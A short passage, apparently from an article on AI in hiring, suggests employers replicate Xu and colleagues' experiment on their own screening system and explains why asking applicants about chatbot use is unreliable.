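
An employer could test for this by running Xu and colleagues' experiment on its own system, using complete applications, the real job post and the same facts in both versions. Asking applicants whether they used AI would be less reliable, because they may fear that admitting it will hurt their chances, and many write part of the text themselves and have a chatbot finish it.
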